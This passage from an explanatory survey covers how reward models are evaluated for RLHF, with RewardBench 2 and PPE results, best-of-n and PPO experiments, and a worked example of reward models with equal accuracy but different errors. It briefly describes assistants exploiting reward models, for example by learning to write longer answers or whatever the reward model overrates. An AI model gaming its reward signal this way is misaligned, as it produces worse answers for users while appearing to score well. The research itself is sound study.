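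In the comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 still had the highest RewardBench 2 score of any reward model with a scalar head, at 84.1. A system that judges by written criteria, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 82.3. Skywork's 84.1 is an average, and its scores varied widely by category. Malik and colleagues report that the same model scored 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on precise instructions. On PPE, the most accurate trained reward model of 2024 matched human votes 66.6% of the time, and Skywork's later model reached 77.3%.

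Larger models score higher on RewardBench 2 when the training data stay the same. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, and the score rose from 72.8 at 8 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, or about one point per doubling. They tried more training settings on the small models, so the true gain may be somewhat larger. But starting from the plain 8-billion-parameter model instead of the instruction-tuned one lowered the score by 7.9 points, more than twice the gain from the larger model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found only marginal gains for scalar reward models up to 70 billion parameters, while models that write out their judgement improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. It compared reward models from different developers, so training data could explain part of the difference between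 the two types.

More data helped on this benchmark too, provided the data were broad. Malik and colleagues used two datasets, a mixture of 270,000 pairs and Skywork's 80,000 pairs. Shrinking either dataset lowered the scores, and combining them gave better scores than using either alone, whichever starting model was used. This doesn't really conflict with the flat RewardBench curves, which came from adding more data from a single source.

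### From accuracy to better responses

Frick and colleagues tested how useful nine reward models were for training an assistant. Each reward model scored 16 responses, written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained nine copies of that assistant, one on each reward model's preferences, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the copies blind and cast 12,190 votes.

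Accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. Both correlations are uncertain. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers selected accuracy after comparing many measures. They had also chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a test can't separate models well when their scores fall in a narrow range.

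The effects on the assistant were modest. The best reward model produced an assistant that would beat the original in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the assistant, including the largest, which had 340 billion parameters. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a clearly better assistant than the 20-billion-parameter one.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with far more reward models, using 113 to choose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from the assistant and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows six of the 17. The assistant was Tulu 3, which averaged 54.1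 before PPO.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Both mixtures | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu mixture, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Deliberately flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Deliberately flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork mixture only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
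| Llama Instruct | Both mixtures | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with it barely improved the assistant. The reward model in the second row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet PPO with it produced an assistant almost 6 points better. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the reward model came from the same model family as the assistant and had trained on similar prompts. PPO worked well when both conditions held and much less well when either failed. The gap remained when they tried a second setting for how far PPO could move the assistant.

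Nine of the reward models met both conditions, with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7. Under PPO, all nine produced assistants within 1.2 points of one another, and higher benchmark scores did not lead to better assistants. Even for best-of-16, the correlation between benchmark score and assistant performance among the nine is 0.72, and it falls to about 0.35 without the weakest model. The benchmark evidently separates good reward models from bad ones much better than it separates good ones from each other, but a developer deciding whether to double the labels again would need to tell good ones apart.

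Later studies also found that reward models with similar scores can lead to very different results. *R-Align* (2026) trained one assistant with each of two reward models that did about equally well on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one assistant kept improving while the other collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests. For images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two small reward models with benchmark accuracies of 59.7% and 60.3%. One led by more than 6 points on detecting invented details, and the other by more than 6 points on reasoning. In that study, benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a reward model improved best-of-n selection, whereas the correlation for text was 0.87.

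*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better assistants than the most accurate ones. Its reward models were small by current standards and covered only relevance, factuality and completeness, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

Size can also matter in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) ran reinforcement learning with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and got the best chat results from the largest. With the smallest, the assistant mainly learned to write longer answers. The 72-billion-parameter model kept answer lengths much more stable and gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference to coding results. Assistants trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench were not reliably better.

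### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

One reason for these mismatches is that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while best-of-n depends only on the highest-scoring response.

In a hypothetical test, two reward models score ten responses whose true quality runs from 1 to 10. Model A misorders only five pairs of neighbours, ranking 9 above 10, 7 above 8, 5 above 6, 3 above 4 and 1 above 2. Model B orders nine of the responses perfectly but gives its highest score to the response of quality 5, perhaps because that response is long and sounds confident. It therefore wrongly ranks that response above those of quality 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each model makes 5 mistakes in the 45 possible pairs, so both have an accuracy of 89%.

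Now let each model choose from a random selection of the ten. The table gives the average true quality of the choice.

| Responses to choose from | Perfect ranking | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

With two responses, the models are hard to tell apart. With all ten, A picks the second-best response and B picks one that is worse than average. B's results rise and then fall as the number of responses grows, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found when they scored best-of-n choices with a gold reward model. Reinforcement learning optimizes against the reward model even more strongly, because it trains the assistant to write more of whatever the reward model overrates.

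More labels would not necessarily fix reward model B. Comparisons between ordinary responses would mostly cover pairs that B already ranks correctly, and only comparisons that include the response it overrates would correct the error.

### Correct rankings with too little spread

Reinforcement learning also requires something of a reward model that accuracy doesn't measure. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can train an assistant arbitrarily slowly.

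Suppose one reward model scores an assistant's three typical responses to a prompt 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same accuracy. But training raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average, so the push is 30 times weaker with the first model. Multiplying all of that model's scores by 30 would help if they were bunched everywhere, but not if the model already spreads its scores widely over responses that this assistant never writes.

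Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the scores over the assistant's own responses. They prove a lower bound on training time proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. Because the variance depends on what the assistant writes, the best reward model for one assistant can be a poor one for another. This may be part of why lineage mattered so much in the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2, though Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

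To check the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter assistant with several reward models on the same scale and judged the results with a gold reward model. A reward model with a perfect ranking but a variance of only 0.11 improved the assistant much more slowly than one with 66% accuracy on the assistant's responses and a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the gold reward.

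The imperfect models raised the gold reward faster at first, but with longer training it levelled off earlier under them and could start to fall. High variance without accuracy didn't help either. The public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores, but not in the gold reward.

### Testing on the responses to be judged

Accuracy is still informative. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks the candidates perfectly is always the best possible choice for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores affects the selection. The failures come mostly from measuring accuracy on the wrong pairs.

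The small example shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Suppose we test each model only on the nine pairs that contain its own top-scoring response. Model A ranks 9 first and is wrong only against 10, so it gets eight of the nine right, or 89%. Model B ranks 5 first and is right only against the four worse responses, so it gets four right, or 44%. Accuracy on these pairs shows Model B's weakness, which accuracy on all 45 pairs did not.

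In the study by Razin and colleagues, reward models that did well on ready-made pairs but poorly on the assistant's own responses were bad at training the assistant and tended to reward the wrong things. The model trained only on ready-made pairs had 76% accuracy on such pairs and 59% on the assistant's responses, while the one trained only on the assistant's responses had 63% and 66%, respectively. A developer who tested only on ready-made pairs would have picked the model that was worse for training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting assistant, and a difference between the test prompts and the prompts in use could weaken it further.

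Matching the test to the task helps, but there is little evidence so far of how much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) built a benchmark for judging how well responses suit individual users and compared its ranking of reward models with their results in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, against 0.14 or less for two benchmarks adapted from existing data. Even with this improvement, a developer who relied on the benchmark would still often choose the wrong reward model.

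A matched test set also needs new pairs over time. Reinforcement learning changes what the assistant writes, so pairs collected before training stop resembling the responses the reward model later scores. Meta kept adding new test pairs for *Llama 2*, but this also kept changing the test set's difficulty.
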